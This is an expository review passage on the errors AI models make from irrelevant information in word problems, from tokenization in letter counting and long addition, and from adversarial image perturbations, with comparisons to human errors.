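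A doubled error rate can still be low if the model rarely erred before. The sentence also came from a search for text that causes errors, much as other experiments optimize images to fool a classifier. The experiment therefore shows that some unrelated sentences mislead reasoning models, but not that a typical one does.

*BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) added distracting information to school math problems written in Bangla. This information misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two models that had scored at least 80% in every school grade without it. However, the models were told to give only the answer, which may have prevented them from working through the problem. Both models also did better on English translations of the original problems, so part of their difficulty was with the language.

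Irrelevant numbers can cause errors even when they appear only in the worked examples that precede a problem. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested examples such as one that asked for a total number of marbles and also gave their weight. The solution was correct and ignored the weight, yet such examples could lower accuracy on problems without irrelevant information. The effect was larger for smaller models, harder tasks and prompts with a higher proportion of such examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model uses the examples to infer what kind of problem is coming. This would explain why Shi and colleagues found that similar examples helped, since their test problems did contain irrelevant information.

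These experiments included recent open models, such as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4, but none of the frontier models released in the second half of 2026. They therefore don't show how often an irrelevant sentence in a word problem misleads the strongest current systems.

### Five ways to make the same problem harder to read

Distractors are one of several features of a problem's presentation that can affect accuracy. Gupta, Liu and Zou compared five such features in one benchmark, CogLoadBench, in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026). They drew on cognitive load theory, which distinguishes the difficulty of a task itself (intrinsic load) from the difficulty its presentation adds (extraneous load).

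The benchmark has three kinds of task:

- **Word problems**, such as working out how many tarts Julia has left after giving some away and getting some back.
- **Chains**, in which one invented substance turns into another several times and the model has to name the first or last.
- **Analogies**, in which the model infers a rule from examples, such as putting an exclamation mark in front of a code, and applies it to a new code.

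Gupta and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights: three versions of Qwen3, one of Gemma 3 and one of Llama 3.1. Each condition had 200 problems of each kind. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after each change.

| Change in presentation | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one problem in the prompt to 50 (20 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
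| From dissimilar to similar distractors | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Adding a multiplication as a second task | 88.3 → 85.1 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 45.0 → 38.6 |
| Shuffling statements across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Leaving part of the problem to be inferred | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

Shuffling caused the largest fall in accuracy on word problems, although it added no text. The prompt contained ten problems of five lines each, and the researchers mixed all the lines together. Each line kept a label giving its problem and original position, so a solver could reconstruct each problem. When the researchers shuffled only the lines within each problem, accuracy fell to 76.3%.

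The number of distractors mattered much less for some models than for others. Going from one word problem to 50 lowered Qwen3-14B's score by only 1.5 percentage points, but lowered Llama 3.1's by about 30. Shuffling across problems, by contrast, lowered every model's score by at least 25 points, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 98% to 65%.

Similar distractors lowered accuracy on analogies, where each one suggested a competing rule, but raised it slightly on chains, where the names in the question identified the right chain. Related material also helped in *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.1-8B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that the main language of Russia is Russian, the model's top completions included "Spanish".

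Gupta and colleagues also tested longer, more realistic texts, asking models to find clauses in legal contracts and answer questions about scientific papers. They scored each answer out of 100 by its overlap with a reference answer. Adding irrelevant passages lowered the average score by 26.9 points for contracts and 22.0 for papers. The averages combine GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, so they don't show how much the two stronger models' scores fell.

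To see whether the five changes affect models in the same way internally, the researchers trained a small network to detect harder presentations of a problem from a model's internal activity before it answers. The network did well on the kinds of change it was trained on, but when the researchers left indirect references or second tasks out of the training data, it detected those changes no better than chance. Cognitive load theory, by contrast, attributes the different kinds of load in people to one limited working memory.

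Gupta and colleagues did not test people. They derived predictions for human performance from earlier psychology experiments but left the comparison to future work.

### Why irrelevant text causes errors

One proposed explanation is that distractors compete for attention. In a transformer, attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. In simplified form, it gives each part *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>* and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

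$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the relevant statement scores 4 and each irrelevant one scores 1. With nine irrelevant statements, the relevant one receives 69% of the attention, and with 49 it receives 29%. If the nine distractors resemble the relevant statement closely enough to score 3 each, its share falls to 23%. A few similar distractors can therefore do more harm than many dissimilar ones.

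The measured effect of irrelevant text can be small. When Niu and colleagues put irrelevant or random text before a question, the score of the correct answer fell slightly in all but one of the models they tested. Training can teach a model to give irrelevant statements much lower scores. Competition from extra text explains little of the damage from shuffling statements, because shuffling adds no text. The models seem to use the order of statements and their closeness to one another to identify which ones belong together.

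Another explanation is that models have learned to expect every number in a problem to matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the problems in training data usually contained only the information needed to solve them. Strohmaier and colleagues support this with a review of 213 studies of language models and word problems. In the most popular collections, most problems need only arithmetic on the given numbers. In two older collections, AI models still answered 60% to 80% of the problems correctly after researchers removed the question.

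In such an environment, using every number is a good rule, but it fails when an experimenter adds an irrelevant one. This explains why training on distractors helps and why telling a model that it may ignore information can improve its answers. It doesn't explain the effect of a remark about sleeping cats, which contains no number.

### Irrelevant information and people

Irrelevant information also makes people less accurate at solving problems. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which it significantly lowered the accuracy of some children and even some adults. One of these studies examined how irrelevant details intrude on the working memory of pupils who are poor at solving problems. CogLoadBench draws on a study by Harp and Mayer (1998), who added interesting but irrelevant details to science texts. Readers then remembered fewer of the main ideas and were worse at applying them.

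Pupils also learn to expect that they will need the numbers given in a problem. Strohmaier and colleagues describe two ways of solving a word problem. A pupil can picture the situation and work out which calculation fits it, or turn the numbers and keywords directly into a calculation. The second way is a shortcut that works for standard school problems but fails when the situation matters. For instance, a pupil can cut only eight 1-metre planks from four 2.5-metre planks, although their total length is 10 metres.

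In the best-known example, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. The problem doesn't contain the information needed to answer. In the original French study of 1980, 78% of first- and second-grade pupils combined the numbers to give an age, such as 36. They may have known that this made no sense but assumed that their teacher wanted a number.

Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and judged the answers by hand. GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to 98.0% of the sampled GSM8K problems but only 80.0% of 39 classic problems that require attention to the situation described. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, scored 51.3% on the classic problems. One classic problem asks how many 1.5-metre pieces of rope someone must tie together to span 12 metres. Division gives eight, but the knots use up some of the rope. GPT-5 gave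 the only correct answer in the models' 25 attempts.

The models did better on the problem about the captain's age, which they often declined to answer. That problem is decades old and widely discussed, so it may have been in their training data. They made more mistakes when the nonsense was less obvious. The reasoning model o3 calculated an answer to 29% of all the nonsensical problems without commenting on the flaw. Telling the models that they were solving a mathematical word problem may have encouraged this, much as a classroom setting does with pupils.

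Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that the models don't make sense of word problems, because the models go directly from text to answer without picturing the situation. Their test doesn't establish this, since they inferred the process from the models' design and did not examine what the models computed. The test does show that models make a kind of error that teachers know well from pupils.

### Which distractors mislead only models

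An extra number that fits the story misleads both people and models. One likely cause is that both have practised on problems in which every number had a use. The errors on GSM-NoOp and on the classic school problems therefore have a human counterpart, even if models and people differ in how often they make them. However, the people most prone to such errors are young pupils, so a model that can solve university mathematics but subtracts the small kiwis has an unusual combination of abilities.

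People probably also share the errors that models make when a problem contains many distractors, or distractors that suggest a competing answer, because both interfere with human memory and learning. The cause may differ, since people have limited working memory while a model can draw on the whole prompt at once.

Mistakes caused by an unrelated sentence at the end of a problem are better candidates for non-human errors. Interesting details impair people's learning from a text, but it is hard to see why a remark about cats would make an adult get a sum wrong. The same sentence also causes mistakes on many different problems, which has no obvious equivalent in people. Until someone tests people on these problems, this judgement rests on intuition.

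Shuffled statements would also trouble people, but perhaps in a different way than they trouble models. Gupta and colleagues predict that shuffling would slow people down, and that indirect references would both slow them down and cause more errors. Someone with a pencil and enough time could use the labels to sort the fifty lines before calculating. The tested models wrote only a brief explanation with each answer, so a fair comparison would limit people's time or let the models write more.

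The indirect references are the most surprising case. Replacing the name of one substance in the chains with "the latter", which referred to the substance named just before it, reduced average accuracy from 91.3% to 54.4%. Most readers would hardly notice the change, so a fall this large would be clearly non-human if people tested on the same chains made few errors.

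## Experiments on letters and digits: errors caused by tokenization

Language models can make errors even when a problem has no unnecessary words, because a way of splitting text into tokens that works well for most purposes may work poorly for counting letters or adding numbers. Researchers have tested how much this matters using spelling questions and long additions. In the most informative experiments, they changed how the text was split into tokens without changing the text itself.

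### How a tokenizer cuts words and numbers

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text (one byte for each ordinary English letter). It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this many times. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

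A tokenizer might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives each token as a number, and the number for "berry" does not show that the token contains two r's. The model has to learn the spelling of its tokens indirectly, from patterns in the training text. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this is why, until recently, language models could not tell how many r's "strawberry" contains.

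Several of OpenAI's tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. People group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567, so that the groups stand for millions, thousands and units. When the grouping starts from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. For example, "123" stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 but for 123,000 in 123456. Other tokenizers, including those of the first two Llama models, give every digit its own token.

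### Adding long numbers

In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google tested how well leading models add. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random additions of two numbers of that length and asked each model to write only the sum. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and the open model Gemma 3 27B.

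Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The scoring was lenient, since a response counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

Two types of error explain most wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if their columns did not line up. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the second number one place to the left gets 1790115. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. In a close-carry error, the model carries a one from a column that adds up to only 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10, as in 11 + 19 = 20.

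| Model | Share of errors that these two types explain |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the numbers.

GPT-5 did significantly better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so adding a digit to each number could make a problem easier. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so at other lengths the last token holds only one or two digits. Bie and colleagues suggest that this mixture of token sizes makes misalignment more likely. Misalignment errors followed the same three-digit pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to group digits in threes. These two models most often shifted a number by three places, the length of one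 full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read single digits, showed no such pattern and usually shifted a number by one place, which is also one token.

However, the models that appear to use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because they have to line up more tokens.

Close-carry errors probably have more to do with the order in which a model writes digits. A person adding on paper works from right to left, so they know each carry before writing the next digit. A model that writes only the answer starts at the left. It has to begin the sum of 4444 and 5555 with a 9 and the sum of 4445 and 5555 with a 1, though the two problems differ only in one final digit. Bie and colleagues cite Baeumel and colleagues, who attributed close-carry errors to this need to look ahead.

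### How small errors add up

A small chance of error at each step can ruin a long answer. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, regardless of how it did on the others. If a problem contains *n* close carries and the model makes no other errors, the chance of a correct answer is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.02, the model answers correctly about 82% of the time when *n* is 10 and about 36% when *n* is 50. About one column in five involves a close carry, so these values of *n* correspond to numbers of about 50 and 250 digits.

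Bie and colleagues tested the independence assumption on problems with exactly 15 close carries. They chose *p* to match each model's error rate and then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The counts for Gemma 3 27B were close to the prediction. Several other models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject a similar formula in which every token of the answer has the same independent chance of being wrong. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on, on eight repetitive tasks such as addition and reversing a list. Their explanation is that a model's attention is slightly inaccurate, and that the inaccuracies build up over a long series of similar tokens until they tip the model into a wrong one. The predicted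 accuracy depends on the length of the task *c*, a noise rate *r*, and the number *q* of directions in which the model could plausibly err. If *q* is 2, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The two formulas behave differently even if *r* is set so that they agree at one length. In the table, length is the number of close carries.

| Close carries | Independent errors, *p* = 0.02 | Accumulating noise, *q* = 2 |
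|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 7% |

Accumulating noise has almost no effect on accuracy in short problems, but makes it fall steeply in longer ones. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Bie and colleagues looked at where the first carrying error occurs in problems with the same number of close carries, while Raju and Netrapalli looked at how overall accuracy changes with length.

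On ordinary addition, the noise formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fitted all three models once the researchers told them to follow a digit-by-digit procedure. The researchers suspect that without that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

### Changing how the digits are grouped

The rhythm in GPT-5's accuracy suggests that tokenization causes errors, but an experiment that changes the grouping is stronger evidence. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits. These models normally group digits from the left. Adding commas in the usual places forced them to group from the right, as in this example:

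| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

Grouping digits into tokens from the right aligns each token of the sum with the same columns of the numbers being added. Grouping from the left breaks this alignment when the sum has one more digit than the numbers. With commas that force grouping from the right, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

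Symbols such as "#" and "$" worked about as well as commas in the same places, so commas probably didn't help by making numbers look more like those in ordinary text. The extra computation that comes with added tokens probably doesn't explain the benefit either, because extra spaces didn't help, and neither did separators that kept the digits grouped from the left.

When GPT-3.5 grouped digits from the left and the sum was longer than both numbers, it answered only 8.25% of problems correctly. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. Singh and Strouse interpret this pattern as a sign that the model follows a systematic but flawed method rather than guessing from similar problems in its training data.

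Separators change the text as well as the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) avoided this by giving Llama-3.1-8B the same text split into different tokens. Grouping digits from the right raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit additions and subtractions from 36.5% to 70.2%, even though its developers had trained it on digits grouped from the left. Since only the grouping changed, it must have caused many of the original errors.

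### Why models miscount letters

The same intervention helped less with letters. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama every character as a separate token, its accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, which still left more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

Llama may have counted less accurately because single-letter tokens were unfamiliar to it. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school mathematics problems one character at a time. The accuracy of a Llama model of the same version and size fell from 82.8% to 69.6%, although that of the larger Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. A model trained on single letters might therefore count them better than Llama did.

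In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) used a much larger set of questions to look for the cause. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and asked seven models to count letters in them or give a letter's position. On average, the models correctly answered 77% of questions about how often a letter occurs, but only 32% of those about where it last occurs.

The researchers then calculated how strongly properties of a string correlated with correct answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. For counting a letter, the number of tokens hardly mattered (−0.05 on average), while the true count mattered more (−0.31). Models tended to fail when a letter occurred several times, whether the word was one token or three. For finding a letter's position, the best model, GPT-4o, did worse when the letter was in a longer token. A letter's position thus seems harder to recover from a long token than its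 presence.

These correlations don't rule out tokenization as a cause of counting errors. They come from comparing words split into different numbers of tokens, but the models were trained almost entirely on multi-letter tokens. If such tokens make counting harder in general, comparing two-token words with three-token words may not reveal it. The models also had to answer with only a number, and none was a reasoning model.

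Tokenization does not destroy the information needed to count letters. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves this with a simple sum. The number of times a letter occurs in a text is the total of its occurrences in each token, so for the r's in "str", "aw" and "berry":

$$1 + 0 + 2 = 3$$

A model's vocabulary is finite, so a table could list how often each letter occurs in each token. With 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table would have 2.6 million entries, far fewer than the billions of weights in a large model. A model that stored this table and added up the right entries would never miscount letters, even without information about their order.

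Boman presents no experiments, and a network that could store such a table may not have learned it, so the argument shows only that tokenization does not make counting impossible. Boman also cautions that if changing the tokens reduces errors, tokenization contributes to them but may not be their only cause.

Tokenization appears to matter more in another benchmark, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. One task was to count the letters in a word. When the models answered without examples or reasoning, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for those of six or more. But words with more tokens are usually longer, so length could explain much of this fall.

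A fairer test compares English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings are less familiar, but tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces, with 1.9 letters per token rather than 3.2 for English words. If unfamiliarity were the problem, models should do worse on random strings. Only 25 of 197 comparisons across the benchmark's tasks showed a significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of them, so smaller tokens seem to help.

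Some errors could not occur without tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model produced the same word again from different tokens, for example by writing "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable" where the original was a single token. Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit and interpret it as a replacement that succeeds at the level of tokens. The model could also have simply failed to replace the word and happened to write it with other tokens.

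The evidence that tokenization causes errors is stronger for digits than for letters. Regrouping digits nearly doubled Llama's accuracy, but most of its counting errors remained when letters were separated. Miscounting probably has at least two sources, since the model has to retrieve the spelling and then keep an accurate count.

### Spelling out, running code and reading bytes

A reasoning model can work around tokenization by spelling a word out before it answers. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect on practical tasks, such as reading a map made of characters. In one task, the model has to work out what text a series of keystrokes produces. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 solved none of these problems, while the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 solved 94% and 100%. On the keystroke tasks, R1 used about a hundred times as many tokens as V3. Another model, o4-mini, restored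 garbled text with 47% accuracy, which fell to 20% when its reasoning effort was reduced.

Leading models now answer the original strawberry question correctly, but this may not reflect a general ability to count letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows examples from November 2025 in which leading chatbots got small variations wrong, such as "strawberry" with an extra r. The paper suggests that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. The examples came from deliberate attempts to find mistakes, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

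Running code removed most of the arithmetic errors. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short program to calculate the sum when it could. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly.

Developers can also avoid multi-letter tokens. Byte-level models such as ByT5 process text one byte at a time, and Larni and colleagues credit them with more robust performance on letter tasks. *Bolmo* (2025) is a recent attempt to extend the approach to newer language models. However, byte sequences are longer. "Strawberry" takes ten bytes instead of three tokens, and if each position attends to itself and everything before it, the number of comparisons rises from 6 to 55. Hou and colleagues also note that models without a tokenizer still struggle with tasks that involve letters, which fits Llama's modest gain from separate letters.

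The large addition experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The newer results on letters include open models from 2026 but none of that year's frontier models. The error rates may therefore be out of date for the strongest systems, particularly when they can reason at length or run code.

### Whole units in reading, speech and arithmetic

People also process language in units larger than letters. In 1976 the psychologist Alice Healy asked readers to mark every t in a passage and found that they often missed the one in "the". She concluded that people read such common words as units. Unlike a language model, a reader who misses a letter can look at the word again.

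Speech is a closer comparison, because a listener has no letters to look at. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues reported that Portuguese adults who had never learned to read struggled to add or remove a sound at the beginning of a spoken word, while those who had learned late in life did much better. The nonreaders could use words but had trouble separating their sounds, much as a model may use the token "berry" correctly but fail to count its r's. Token boundaries can also obscure sounds. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2's internal activity predicted a word's pronunciation better when its tokens matched its sound structure.

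A fair test of letter counting would ask people about words they hear and require an answer before they can spell the word out. They would probably make mistakes too, especially with repeated letters. If so, miscounting has a partial human counterpart, although a model may miscount even when the word is written in its prompt.

Schoolchildren also make errors in carrying and in lining up columns, and these errors can be systematic. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many pupils' wrong answers follow from a consistent faulty procedure, such as always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. Being less accurate on longer problems isn't specifically non-human either, since a person who occasionally slips will also make more mistakes in a longer sum.

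The pattern of carrying errors looks less human. Singh and Strouse describe the number of carries as "a human notion of difficulty" and found that it had little effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model scored at least 96.8% when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits suggested a long chain of carries without producing one. Someone working from right to left would have little reason to find the second kind of problem harder. However, someone who had to say the sum from left to right without writing anything down might well make these errors too, so they could result from the order of working.

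GPT-5's better results when the number of digits is a multiple of three are the strongest candidate for a non-human error pattern. People adding two long numbers on paper have no obvious reason to find 60 digits easier than 59. They might show a similar pattern if an experimenter printed the digits in groups of three from the left, with one or two left over at the end. This would impose the machine's limit on people, as Firestone recommends, and test whether the grouping alone is enough to produce the error. Developers can choose a different grouping, so even a clearly non-human pattern of this kind may reflect a removable design choice rather than a fixed limit on the network's rationality.

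## Experiments with inputs optimized to cause errors

Tokenization causes errors by accident, but researchers also search deliberately for inputs that make a network fail. An adversarial example is an input that an optimization procedure has altered, usually slightly, so that a network gives a wrong output. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see. An image classifier then labelled the panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

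### From the gradient to the altered image

A classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s can be as simple as a weighted sum. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the products. If the total is positive the answer is 3, and if it is negative the answer is 7. Here is such a classifier for an image of only four pixels:

| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Product | Altered brightness | Product |
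|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.4** | | **−0.2** |

The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. To lower the total, they darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by at most 0.2, but together they lower it by 0.6, which is enough to change the network's answer from 3 to 7.

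In general, the largest possible shift is

$$\epsilon \times m \times n$$

where *ε* is the largest change allowed in any pixel, *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of pixels. The four-pixel image needed a change of about 0.07 per pixel. An image of 784 pixels with the same total and the same average weight would need only about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary digital image can record (1/255). Larger images usually have larger totals too, but the products in an ordinary image partly cancel out, while the attacker's changes all push the same way. Random speckle also cancels out. If all 784 weights are the same size, its typical effect is 28 times smaller than that of the attacker's pattern.

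In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the attacker first computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error would grow as each pixel became brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. The simplest attack moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increases the error:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

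Here *x* is the image, *J* is the network's error on the correct label, ∇<sub>x</sub>*J* is the gradient and *η* is the change to the image. Stronger attacks take many small steps. They recompute the gradient at each step and keep every pixel within *ε* of its original value.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. Designers favour nearly linear components because these make networks easier to train. The success of the one-step attack supports this view. When each pixel could change by 0.25, which still left the digits readable, the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network, tested on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

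*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity behind this argument. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and act as a single weighted sum within each one. An image and its altered version lay in different regions, but they should lie in the same one if linearity were the whole explanation. The path between them also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction, so networks are less linear along the direction of the attack than the argument requires.

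However, a network's vulnerability may not depend on anything it has learned. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained networks of a common design for images, with random weights. They proved that a single short gradient step flips such a network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. The step's length is roughly the length of the image, treated as a vector, divided by the square root of the number of entries in that vector. For a small colour image with 3,072 entries, the step is about 1/55 of the image's length, up to a constant factor that the proof doesn't specify. The proof assumes smooth components and layers that don't widen much. It doesn't explain why training fails to remove the vulnerability.

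### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the problem to the data. They argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but that a small change can reverse. Let *y* be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly image *x* shows a feature. The feature's usefulness is its average agreement with the label, and its robust usefulness is what remains after the most damaging permitted change *δ*:

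$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Suppose the shape of the ears has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can reduce it by 0.1, to 0.7. The shape is still a good guide. A fine texture might have a usefulness of 0.6 that the attacker can reduce by 0.9, to −0.3, so that the texture points to the wrong answer. A network trained only on unaltered images gains by using both features.

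To show that such patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet (larger photographs) |
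|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class, with that label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class, with that label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people can see would have learned to label real dogs as cats. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something useful from the invisible changes.

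The theory also explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

They concede that adversarial examples can have other causes. Nakkiran, for example, constructed some that a new network could not use to learn to classify ordinary images. The faint patterns may also be less alien than they look, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with features that people recognise.

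In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that such patterns are more than noise and distinguishes two possibilities. They may be real features that people cannot perceive, just as some birds see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. They may also be artefacts, which the processing method creates but which can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare shows where the light source is, although there is no flare in the scene itself.

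Buckner connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. People expect the next emerald to be green, and Goodman could find no purely logical reason for preferring that prediction. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Networks have no such history, so they may generalise from similarities that people would never consider, and some of these may lead to better predictions. Buckner speculates that features of this kind could help explain how the AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of proteins better than human scientists did.

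He doesn't claim to know which adversarial errors reflect real features. He suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether acting on it changes the thing it is supposed to belong to. If a feature passed both tests, a network that used it would be wrong only by the human standard. The argument is weaker for the altered panda, because the photograph does show a panda, even if its pixels might also predict something else.

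### The range of images that a network accepts

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) proposes a geometric explanation based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat". If this set extends in almost every direction, it fills so much of the space of images that any picture, including one of a dog, lies close to an image the network would call a cat.

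They sampled the set by starting from random noise and adjusting it along the gradient until the network was at least 90% sure that it showed the chosen class. They then calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in, mainly with a measure called the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each *λ* is the amount of variation in one direction. If images vary equally in three directions, *d* is 3. If the three amounts are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, *d* is 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. For comparison, the researchers applied the same formula to ordinary photographs of a class.

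| Network and images | Numbers per image | Dimension of the network's set | Dimension of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard classifier, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of places | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP, a model that matches images to text, accepted as wide a range of images for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The mismatch is exponential because each added dimension multiplies the volume. If every dimension doubled the number of distinct images, 10 dimensions would give about a thousand images and 250 would give about 10<sup>75</sup>.

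A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave lower dimensions for the networks. These are minimum estimates, and they still far exceed the dimensions for natural images. Across 18 networks, the ones that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets. Most of the sampled images looked like noise to people. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

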